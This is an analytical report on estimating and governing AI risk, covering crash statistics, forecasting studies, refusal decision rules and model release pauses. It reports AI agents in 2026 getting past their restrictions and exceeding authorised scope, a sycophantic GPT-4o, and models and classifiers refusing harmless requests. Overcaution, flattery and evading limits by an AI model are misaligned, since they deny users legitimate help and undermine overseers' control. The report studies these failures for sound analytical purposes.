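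The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. A lower crash rate than that average shows that replacing average driving with Waymo's reduces crashes, but not that Waymo drives as well as an attentive person could. In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than those in recent models, so the age of the cars explained little of the gap. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco as its benchmark. Their work is closer to a taxi service, but Waymo had then driven only about a million miles there without a driver.

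Waymo's totals also combine all the software versions it has used, which makes the averages more precise but could hide a bad update. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million a month. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for one month, there would be about 22 such crashes instead of 11. The increase would stand out in that month's count, but the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles. The long record is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than average drivers on the streets they used, but much weaker evidence about next month's software, or about freeways and snow, which the comparison doesn't cover.

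Outsiders can't make even the basic comparison for other operators. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, has 41 driverless crashes in the federal reports that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that without mileage, a crash count reflects a fleet's size and where it drives as well as how safely it drives.

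An incident rate needs mileage from the same fleet as the incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided incidents from the AI Incident Database by the miles companies reported in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. But the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California, so the result is not the incident rate of any actual fleet.

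## When experience makes experts better judges of risk

Few AI teams have as much data for calculating risk as Waymo, so most often rely on people with long experience. Some of these people can sense danger before anybody can measure it, while others are only confident. Psychologists have a fairly good idea of how to tell the two groups apart, mostly by the kind of work they learned from.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

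Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were often excellent, while Daniel Kahneman studied the errors in such judgements. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They treat intuition as recognition, in which a situation resembles earlier ones and the answer comes from memory. Such intuition is reliable only if the environment is regular enough that some signs reliably precede certain outcomes, and if the person has had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

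Nurses who care for newborn babies can meet both conditions. Researchers interviewed nurses who had detected life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain at first how they did it, but when asked about particular babies, they identified a set of signs, some not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A fire captain in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding fails the second. There may be signs that the building is about to collapse, but he has never had the chance to learn them.

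Asking experts how sure they are doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust their judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it is flimsy. A team learns more by asking what an expert has practised on and how soon she found out whether she was right.

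Skill is often narrower than a job title suggests, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors who are good at checking financial records may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a security engineer who recognises stolen accounts at a glance may have no special skill in judging whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, and she and her managers may not notice where her skill ends.

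Simple formulas often do better than people when the available signs only weakly predict the outcome. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with professionals. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency, since people may judge the same file differently on different days. A team could therefore use a formula to sort its routine misuse reports. But building one takes many similar cases, a measurable outcome and stable conditions, so formulas are little use for a hazard that has led to only two incidents.

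### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* if it gives plentiful and accurate feedback, and *wicked* if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His example of a wicked one is an early twentieth-century physician in New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms appeared. The physician examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his unwashed hands infected them. His diagnoses therefore always proved right, so more practice could only have made him more confident in them.

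Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, suggest comparing the cases a person learned from with those she now has to judge. The environment is kind if the two sets differ only randomly, and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a manager who hires people with high test scores never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. If the local university lowers its standards, her new applicants will differ from those she learned from. If she gives everyone she hires an excellent mentor, the test will seem to predict success better than it does.

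The pharmacy chain has such mismatches too, because its filter keeps some questions from the chatbot and a campaign for parents changes who is asking. More experience doesn't correct these mismatches. Somebody who has read a million conversations that passed the filter knows hardly more about the blocked questions than somebody who has read a thousand. Caution can also stop people learning. Psychologists call this the *hot stove effect*: people avoid an option that once turned out badly, so they never discover whether the bad result was just bad luck. If a company blocks a whole topic after one embarrassing answer, it stops getting evidence about how the model would usually handle it.

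### Which AI risks people can learn to judge

These conditions differ a great deal from one AI risk to another. The table gives a rough picture for a large chatbot service.

| Risk | When the team learns the outcome | Cases to learn from | What the team doesn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Hours to days | Very many | Spam that nobody reports |
| False refusals | Minutes, if somebody reads the request | Very many | Users who give up without complaining |
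| Harmful medical advice | Days to months | Few confirmed | Most of what users do afterwards |
| Dependence on a chatbot, loss of skills | Months to years | Hard to count | How the same people would have fared without it |
| Catastrophe | Perhaps never | None or almost none | Nearly everything |

Spam review comes close to a kind environment, because a reviewer who blocks a group of accounts soon learns from complaints or appeals whether she was right. She has to update her skills as spammers change their methods, but people can still develop skill against an opponent. Kahneman and Klein count poker and even warfare among the activities in which people can learn to judge well.

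False refusals give even faster feedback, because a reviewer can often recognise one just by reading the request. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a process on a computer, any programmer can see the mistake. Borderline requests are harder to judge. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may come from a worried parent or from someone in despair, and the reviewer may never find out which. Complaints about refusals arrive every day, whereas reports of harm from an answer are rare and late. Reviewers who learn mainly from complaints will tend to find the policy too strict, while those who handle only injury reports will tend to find it too lax, so each group should see a random sample of the other's cases.

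*Harmful advice* lies in between. Doctors and pharmacists can recognise a wrong dose because they have years of practice with prescriptions. They have much less practice predicting which customers will follow the advice, since few customers come back to tell them.

With *slow social harm*, experts get plenty of quick feedback about the wrong thing, which is worse than getting no feedback. For example, users' immediate approval made the sycophantic version of GPT-4o look like an improvement.

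Catastrophes give people almost no experience to learn from. Kahneman and Klein describe a long study in which highly educated, experienced specialists predicted political events years ahead no better than untrained newspaper readers. Specialists can still be good judges of parts of the problem. A virologist knows how laboratory procedures fail, and a security engineer knows how intruders get past a filter. A team can give considerable weight to their answers to those questions and less to their estimates of the whole risk.

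### A forecasting tournament scored three years later

Forecasting tournaments allow a more direct test of expertise. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 89 experts on these subjects and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed groups. They could revise their forecasts after each discussion. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

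By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcome of each of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
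| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence, which would favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

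The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

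*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two other contests with a different result, which Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organised from 2021. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in the first contest, and again in the second even though they could have learned from the first. AI experts underestimated progress even more. Because results differ between contests, a team can't assume that either group will better predict how the next model performs.

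Both groups in the 2022 tournament easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat a formula that assumed no change or one that continued the existing trend. Many of the questions suited simple formulas because they were about rare events, which did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. OpenAI's deployment simulation had the same difficulty beating a forecast that reused the previous model's rates. Teams that score their experts should also score a no-change forecast and a trend forecast for comparison.

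Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but none that it beat the trend.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose estimates of long-term risk to believe. But accuracy on the 38 questions, which covered the next three years, had close to zero correlation with estimates of the risk of the various catastrophes by 2100. Short-term skill may still be relevant to long-term questions, but these scores can't settle the dispute. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

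### What forecasters expected of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested a more practical question, whether language models help beginners with laboratory work, and reported the opposite result. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the usual safety filters.

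The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) succeeded. While the trial was running, its organisers asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions from 77 people. Parry and colleagues report the medians, shown here with the assumptions Hong and colleagues made when planning the trial.

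| Source | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

(The 30 biosecurity experts gave medians between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.)

The forecasts of success were clearly too high. If the true success rate with language models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been less than one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.4%. The trial is less conclusive about how much the models helped. The difference between the groups could plausibly range from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the language-model group, which excludes the 15-point gain that the forecasters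 expected. But with so few successes, the ratio of their success rates could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may still have doubled a very small chance of success.

Virologists made the largest errors, even though they know this work best. Judging by the table, their main mistake was to overestimate beginners. They expected nearly a third to succeed without AI, perhaps because experts forget how hard a procedure is to learn. Their forecast of the proportional benefit from language models was the lowest of any group's and the closest to the result. Their experience was with trained colleagues, so their mixed record may be a case of fractionated expertise.

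The trial included only 17 virologists, however, and the differences between the groups are noisy. A gap as large as the one between the virologists' 40% and everyone else's 20% would arise by chance about 7% of the time. When Parry and colleagues resampled the answers, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. The order is probably real for this trial, but one trial isn't enough to establish that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject.

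The trial's planners misjudged the difficulty of tasks in both directions, even though they had consulted experts and run a pilot. They overestimated how many beginners would assemble DNA or produce a virus. They expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group succeeded.

As they gained experience between the second and eighth weeks, participants who used language models came to think them less helpful. The internet group, which had no feedback to correct its belief, became more convinced that language models would have helped.

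### How the result changed estimates of outbreak risk

Before the trial's result was known, the forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028 (at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage). Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

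Such a small revision can be reasonable. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and the trial provided no evidence about accidents in professional laboratories. Someone who thought beginners with chatbots accounted for a tenth of the risk could reasonably lower their total estimate by at most a tenth, however surprising the result. Those who raised their estimates may have done so for other reasons, since three months had passed and they had seen the other participants' forecasts.

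The second set of estimates covered a much narrower range than the first. The trial may have settled some disagreements, but people also move towards each other's numbers when they see them, so this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The same caution applies to the participants' forecasts for a repeat of the trial in 2026. Half expected between 6% and 7.5% of the group with language models to succeed, but even if the true rate were 7%, chance alone could put the result in a group of 77 anywhere from about 3% to 13%.

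### The same models, tested on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without language models. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, each worked in only one condition. Beginners were 4.16 times as accurate with language models as without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had no language models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

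The participants in both studies used largely the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. In the laboratory trial, a later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two studies were fairly small and measured different things, but their results fit the explanation that the models gave beginners a lot of information they could use on a screen, while laboratory work also required steady hands, practice and the ability to notice a wrong answer. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube, where they could watch somebody do the work, as more helpful than any single language model.

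A benefit at one step of a long procedure can also be too small to detect in the overall result. In the trial, 69% of the people with language models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that the other two core tasks had success rates of 30% and 40% in both groups, and that the tasks were independent. The share of people completing all three tasks would then rise only from 6.6% to 8.3%, a difference that a trial of this size could not detect.

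Forecasters thus underestimated what models could do on tests and overestimated how much models would help people in practice. Raising or lowering every estimate would correct one error and worsen the other, so a team has to ask separately how good the model will be and what else a person needs in order to cause harm. A more convincing artificial voice would make the voice company's model more capable, but a fraudster would still have to find a victim, keep up the conversation and collect the money. Capability may matter more in frauds that happen entirely online, because they involve fewer practical steps.

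Results from mid-2025 can't set an upper limit for later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because people will become better at using the models. Some parts of the result may also become outdated sooner than others. Models in the trial often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and a newer model might not make that mistake. Beginners' clumsiness with equipment will probably change more slowly, unless the model also controls machines that do the work. The interval up to 2.62 describes uncertainty about the models available in the summer of 2025 and doesn't allow for progress since then. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with newer models.

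### Why near misses reassure people

Experience can also make people worse judges of risk, because they may take the good outcome of a near miss as evidence that they were safe. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers evaluate near misses as successes and so feel safer, even if the calculated risk is the same. In one of the paper's experiments, everybody received data on earlier failures, and one group also received a paragraph about near misses, so the effect of knowing about near misses could be separated from the effect of knowing the failure rate.

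How people interpret a near miss affects what they do next. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied situations such as hurricanes and storms that threatened oil rigs. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. Complacency after a near miss is therefore common but not inevitable. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes research on two hurricanes in 1996, which found no evidence that residents of South Carolina ignored warnings about the second because the first had missed them.

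Near misses can lower a team's estimate of how often an error causes harm, yet raise its estimate of total harm if they show that errors are more frequent than expected. Suppose the pharmacy chain expected 100 wrong doses a year and thought that one in 1,000 would put a customer in hospital, which makes 0.1 expected hospital cases a year. Its pharmacists then log 300 wrong doses in a year, none of which harms anybody. If the chain gives its earlier belief the same weight as a record of one hospital case in 1,000 wrong doses, its new estimate is one case in 1,300. But it now expects 300 wrong doses a year, so it should raise its estimate of hospital cases from 0.1 to 300/1,300, or about 0.23 a year.

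A near-miss log should also record whether a planned safeguard or luck prevented the harm. If a pharmacist catches a dosing error during a required check, the safeguard has worked, and the pharmacy chain can rely on it again to some extent. The chain can't count on the same outcome if she noticed the error only because a customer happened to repeat the dose aloud.

### Erosion that became normal

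Repeated near misses can gradually change what an organisation regards as safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the Space Shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber rings should have sealed. Engineers had found gas damage to such rings after several earlier flights, although the original design allowed for none.

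Each time, NASA and the company that built the boosters analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and continued to fly. They then judged the next case against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, when people come to treat something they once saw as a warning as normal. She emphasised that the people involved mostly followed the rules, and that each decision seemed reasonable given the previous one.

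The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to the reasoning behind these decisions. On one flight, a ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not fully understand the joint. He compared continuing to fly with playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot gives little assurance about the next.

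Feynman also reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers tended to say 1 in 100 and managers 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The flight record before the accident could not have settled this disagreement. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely. On the engineers' estimate the chance of that was 79%, and on the managers' it was almost 100%, so the record favoured the managers by only 1.3 to 1. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights rule out only a loss rate above about 1 in 8. The 25th flight changed the balance to nearly 800 to 1 in favour of the engineers. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. (It changed the design after 1986, so there was no single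 true rate.)

Before the Challenger accident, the useful evidence was the damage to the O-rings, and the engineers who worked with the hardware were best placed to see it. But not every anomaly leads to a disaster, and an organisation that stopped for all of them would never launch anything. Feynman's test was whether the engineers could explain and predict the damage. They couldn't, because it varied from flight to flight for reasons they did not understand.

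AI teams can fall into the same pattern. Suppose the pharmacy chain planned to investigate whenever pharmacists logged more than five wrong doses a week. After two months at seven a week without an injury, somebody raises the limit to ten to reduce investigations. A year later the chain tolerates twenty. To make this drift visible, the team can keep the original limit in its risk register and record the reason for every change. "Nobody has been hurt yet" should not count as a reason by itself, but an explanation of the errors might if it also predicts next month's number. OpenAI avoided this kind of drift when its long-running model kept getting around restrictions. It paused access even though it had not reported any serious damage.

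### What training, teams and track records can improve

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast comes from tournaments on world politics that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers and colleagues, 2014) tested training and teamwork by randomly assigning volunteers to them. The training taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Teams shared information and discussed their reasons. After the first year, the organisers also grouped the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. Training, teamwork and elite grouping each improved both calibration and discrimination.

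Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that the training, which took an hour or less, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years. The effect was modest, but good for such short training. Practice also helped, as one would expect in a fairly kind environment, where forecasters answered many clear questions and soon learned the outcomes.

Combining forecasts also helps people who are already good. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of ordinary participants. But the superforecasters were only about 1.5% of a self-selected group, and tournament questions are more clear-cut than the ones organisations face. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, found too little data to settle whether such people forecast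 better than specialists.

A short track record can be mostly luck. Suppose 50 employees each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. There is a 42% chance that at least one gets nine or more right. A company that makes its best performer the chief forecaster on that basis may be rewarding luck. It should first check whether the person also does well on a second set of questions.

Teams can sometimes make a wicked environment kinder. In experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people who watched a computer simulate one outcome after another gave quite accurate answers to probability questions that people usually get wrong. A release manager could watch a hundred simulated runs of 24 launches, where each launch has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. About 79 of the runs would end without a disaster, which might make her less impressed by her own clean record. She can learn from the simulation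 what a 1 in 100 risk looks like, but not whether her own product's risk is 1 in 100, because somebody has to enter that figure first.

That difficulty also limits how much a team can learn about rare disasters from a track record. People build track records on questions that are settled within months or a few years, and for which a probability of 10% or 60% is often sensible. Such questions hardly test whether someone can distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. In the first survey of outbreak risk for 2028, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Among the 15 people who had predicted the laboratory trial most accurately, the middle half still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

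## Judging which policies are reasonable in practice

Teams estimate risks in order to set rules, such as which requests a chatbot refuses, who may use a model and when to stop training it. A rule can err by allowing something that causes harm or by blocking something harmless. Stricter rules reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. A policy is reasonable if, given the evidence the team had when choosing it, its errors could be expected to do less damage than those of the alternatives.

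### When a restriction is worth its cost

Suppose a team is deciding whether its chatbot should answer a certain kind of request. Let *p* be the probability that an answer leads to harm, *H* the harm that a refusal would then avert, and *C* the cost of refusing. If the team allows the request, it accepts an expected avoidable loss of *pH*. If it refuses, it pays *C*. It should therefore refuse when

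*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*

If a refusal costs the customer $2 in lost time and would avert $10,000 of harm, the threshold for refusing is a 1 in 5,000 probability of harm. A team that puts the probability at 1 in 1,000 is right to refuse, even though 999 of every 1,000 people it turns away would have done no harm. It would make the same decision at 1 in 500 or 1 in 4,000, so a better estimate is worth getting only when the plausible values lie on both sides of the threshold.

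*H* covers only the harm that the refusal prevents. If a search engine gives the same answer within a minute, *H* is close to zero, however alarming the topic. *C* can be much more than annoyance, for example when a parent urgently needs to know whether a child has swallowed too much of a medicine. Customers bear most of *C*, while the victims of fraud or violence may never have used the product, so a company that listens only to its customers will tend to be too lax.

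### A filter for rare requests

Harmful requests are usually rare, so even an accurate filter can block far more benign requests than harmful ones. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and 1% of benign ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones, so fewer than 1% of the blocked requests would be harmful.

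The filter is still worth having if 90 × *H* exceeds 9,999 × *C*, where *H* is now the average harm averted by stopping one harmful request. *H* must therefore be at least 111 times *C*, or $222 if a wrongly blocked request costs $2. If only one harmful request in 1,000 would have led to actual harm, that harm has to exceed $222,000. A filter against instructions for poisoning somebody would easily meet this condition, unlike one against rude limericks.

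A second check can improve this trade-off. It examines only the 10,089 flagged requests, so it can be slower and more careful. Suppose it confirms 90% of the harmful requests and releases 95% of the benign ones. The system then stops 81 harmful requests and about 500 benign ones. Compared with the first filter alone, it lets through nine more harmful requests but wrongly refuses about 9,500 fewer benign ones. Ignoring the resources the second check uses, this system is better when *H* is between about 6 and 1,055 times *C*. Above that range, the harm from the nine extra requests outweighs the benefit of fewer false refusals, and the team should use the first filter alone.

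The team can also apply the filter only to topics where harmful requests are more common. On a topic where 1 request in 100 is harmful, the same filter stops 9,000 harmful and 9,900 benign requests per million, so it is worth using when *H* exceeds 1.1 times *C*.

The 90% catch rate applies to single requests, but people can try again. If each rewording has an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Most legitimate customers will give up long before then. A filter that judges each request separately is therefore less effective against determined attackers than its catch rate suggests, unless the company also notices repeated attempts and suspends the account.

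### How often models refuse legitimate requests

Developers report that their newest models seldom refuse harmless requests. Anthropic found very low rates of such refusals for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on sensitive subjects, and later described Claude Opus 5's rate as among the lowest of any recent model. These tests cover only the model's own answers, but many products also have *classifiers*, separate models that screen conversations and can block a request the main model would have answered.

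In August 2026, Jordan tested six models on 7,664 prompts from public test sets, 5,914 of them benign (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). The models refused almost none of the harmless requests in the older sets, but roughly 15% to 45% of those in the newer sets. These sets collect requests that look dangerous but aren't, so the rates are far higher than an ordinary customer would experience. Still, they show that false refusals haven't disappeared. A classifier made many of the blocks for Opus 5, so a developer has to test the whole product to count false refusals.

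Developers can reduce false refusals by making a classifier more accurate or by permitting more, and a falling count doesn't show which they did. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic expected the model's new cybersecurity classifiers to trigger 85% less often, and that the share of tasks triggering them on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. Part of the drop may come from a change in the rules, because Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities but not compiled programs, which attackers search more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a more capable model, says that the model's classifiers still block some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution". They cause fewer false refusals than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

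Sometimes a new model makes fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests about cybersecurity much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refuses a larger share of legitimate ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on *H*, *C* and the base rate, which can't be determined from the two refusal rates alone.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found that a total refusal rate is even less informative. They used 141 prompts about protein design, in sets of three that describe the same task for different targets. For example, the prompts in one set ask for a molecule that binds to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin under strict US controls. They call the last kind *dual-use*, because the knowledge can serve both research and harm. They gave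 each prompt to 19 models five times, and refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

They measure how well a model tells the targets apart by subtracting the share of benign prompts it refuses from the share of dual-use prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, though it ranked only seventh in total refusals. Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts, 95% of the total, so it can't have scored above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use prompts. Refusing more benign requests without stopping more dangerous ones fails the decision rule at any value of *H*.

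A perfect score wouldn't necessarily be ideal either, because the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research. A molecule that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote. For comparison, Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 prompts that openly ask for help with something harmful. Eight models refused these at least 95% of the time, but three refused only one attempt in 75.

### Two rules that OpenAI relaxed

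OpenAI's early cap on the length of GPT-3's outputs is a simple example of a restriction that did little. OpenAI introduced it because people who ran earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then tried longer outputs with a small number of customers and found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke its rules. With *H* that low, even a small inconvenience to customers is too much. However, OpenAI published no figures from the pilot, and customers who join a pilot may be more careful than others, which would make the cap look less useful than it is. Another restriction was less of a burden than one might expect. Customers liked the limits on how much they could use the model because these also limited their bills.

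OpenAI's change to its image rules in March 2025 was larger and more controversial. ChatGPT had just gained a much better image generator, and the company replaced many blanket refusals with narrower rules. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the change in an essay (*Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, 2025). She argued that people who imagine worst cases undervalue small everyday benefits and rarely count what is lost when a company forbids something. She added that staff at AI companies should not decide what others may create.

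Some of the old refusals had been plainly bad. The model had declined to make a person in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied that being either was offensive. Under the new rules, it could depict public figures unless they opted out, and it could show hate symbols in some educational or cultural settings. OpenAI chose stricter protections for users under 18. Jang expected some people to read the change as "OpenAI lowering its safety standards" and thought that reading was unfair to the work behind it.

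Critics objected to the opt-out list in particular. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) noted that politicians seemed either to have chosen not to opt out or not to have known they could. In October 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that ChatGPT did so for about half of them. Anika Collier Navaroli, a fellow at the centre, feared that such images would come to seem normal and make malicious ones more effective. OpenAI was much stricter with its video app, Sora, arguing that realistic video and audio raise more serious concerns about deception.

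People also caused harm in a way the essay hadn't discussed. By April 2025, they were using ChatGPT to fake accident photos and receipts for insurance claims, according to an article from USENIX, a computing research association. This is weak evidence against the new rules, because the old rules on public figures and hate symbols wouldn't have stopped someone from faking a photo of a scratched bumper. The fraud became easier mainly because the images became more realistic.

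Jang's essay doesn't specify how OpenAI would measure the effects of the new rules or what result would make it reverse them. Jang could have cited the modest number of harmful deepfakes counted in the 2024 elections, but didn't. The main argument is about who should decide and whose losses count, which is a legitimate reason for a policy, but evidence can't test it. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that OpenAI may also have changed its rules because competitors such as xAI already allowed more.

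Later figures cover only one of the two errors, which is letting forbidden images through. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests with prompts designed to produce such images. Users would have seen a forbidden image for 1.1% or 1.4% of these prompts, depending on the model, compared with 1.6% for the previous version. This difference could be due to chance. OpenAI now also judges its safeguards more by the harm an image could do than by whether it matches a forbidden category. But the card gives no rate of false refusals, which were a large part of the case for changing the rules.

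### Tightening after the incidents of 2026

The breaches of 2026 led both OpenAI and Anthropic to tighten their rules. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

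In September, after another agent got past its restrictions, OpenAI paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

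The decision rule easily justifies these pauses. A company that has just discovered its isolation fails should raise *p* considerably, and the next victim might be a hospital. A few weeks' delay costs the company money but does little permanent damage, and the company can end the pause at any time. Anthropic also raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Fable 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. Without numbers for the two labels, outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

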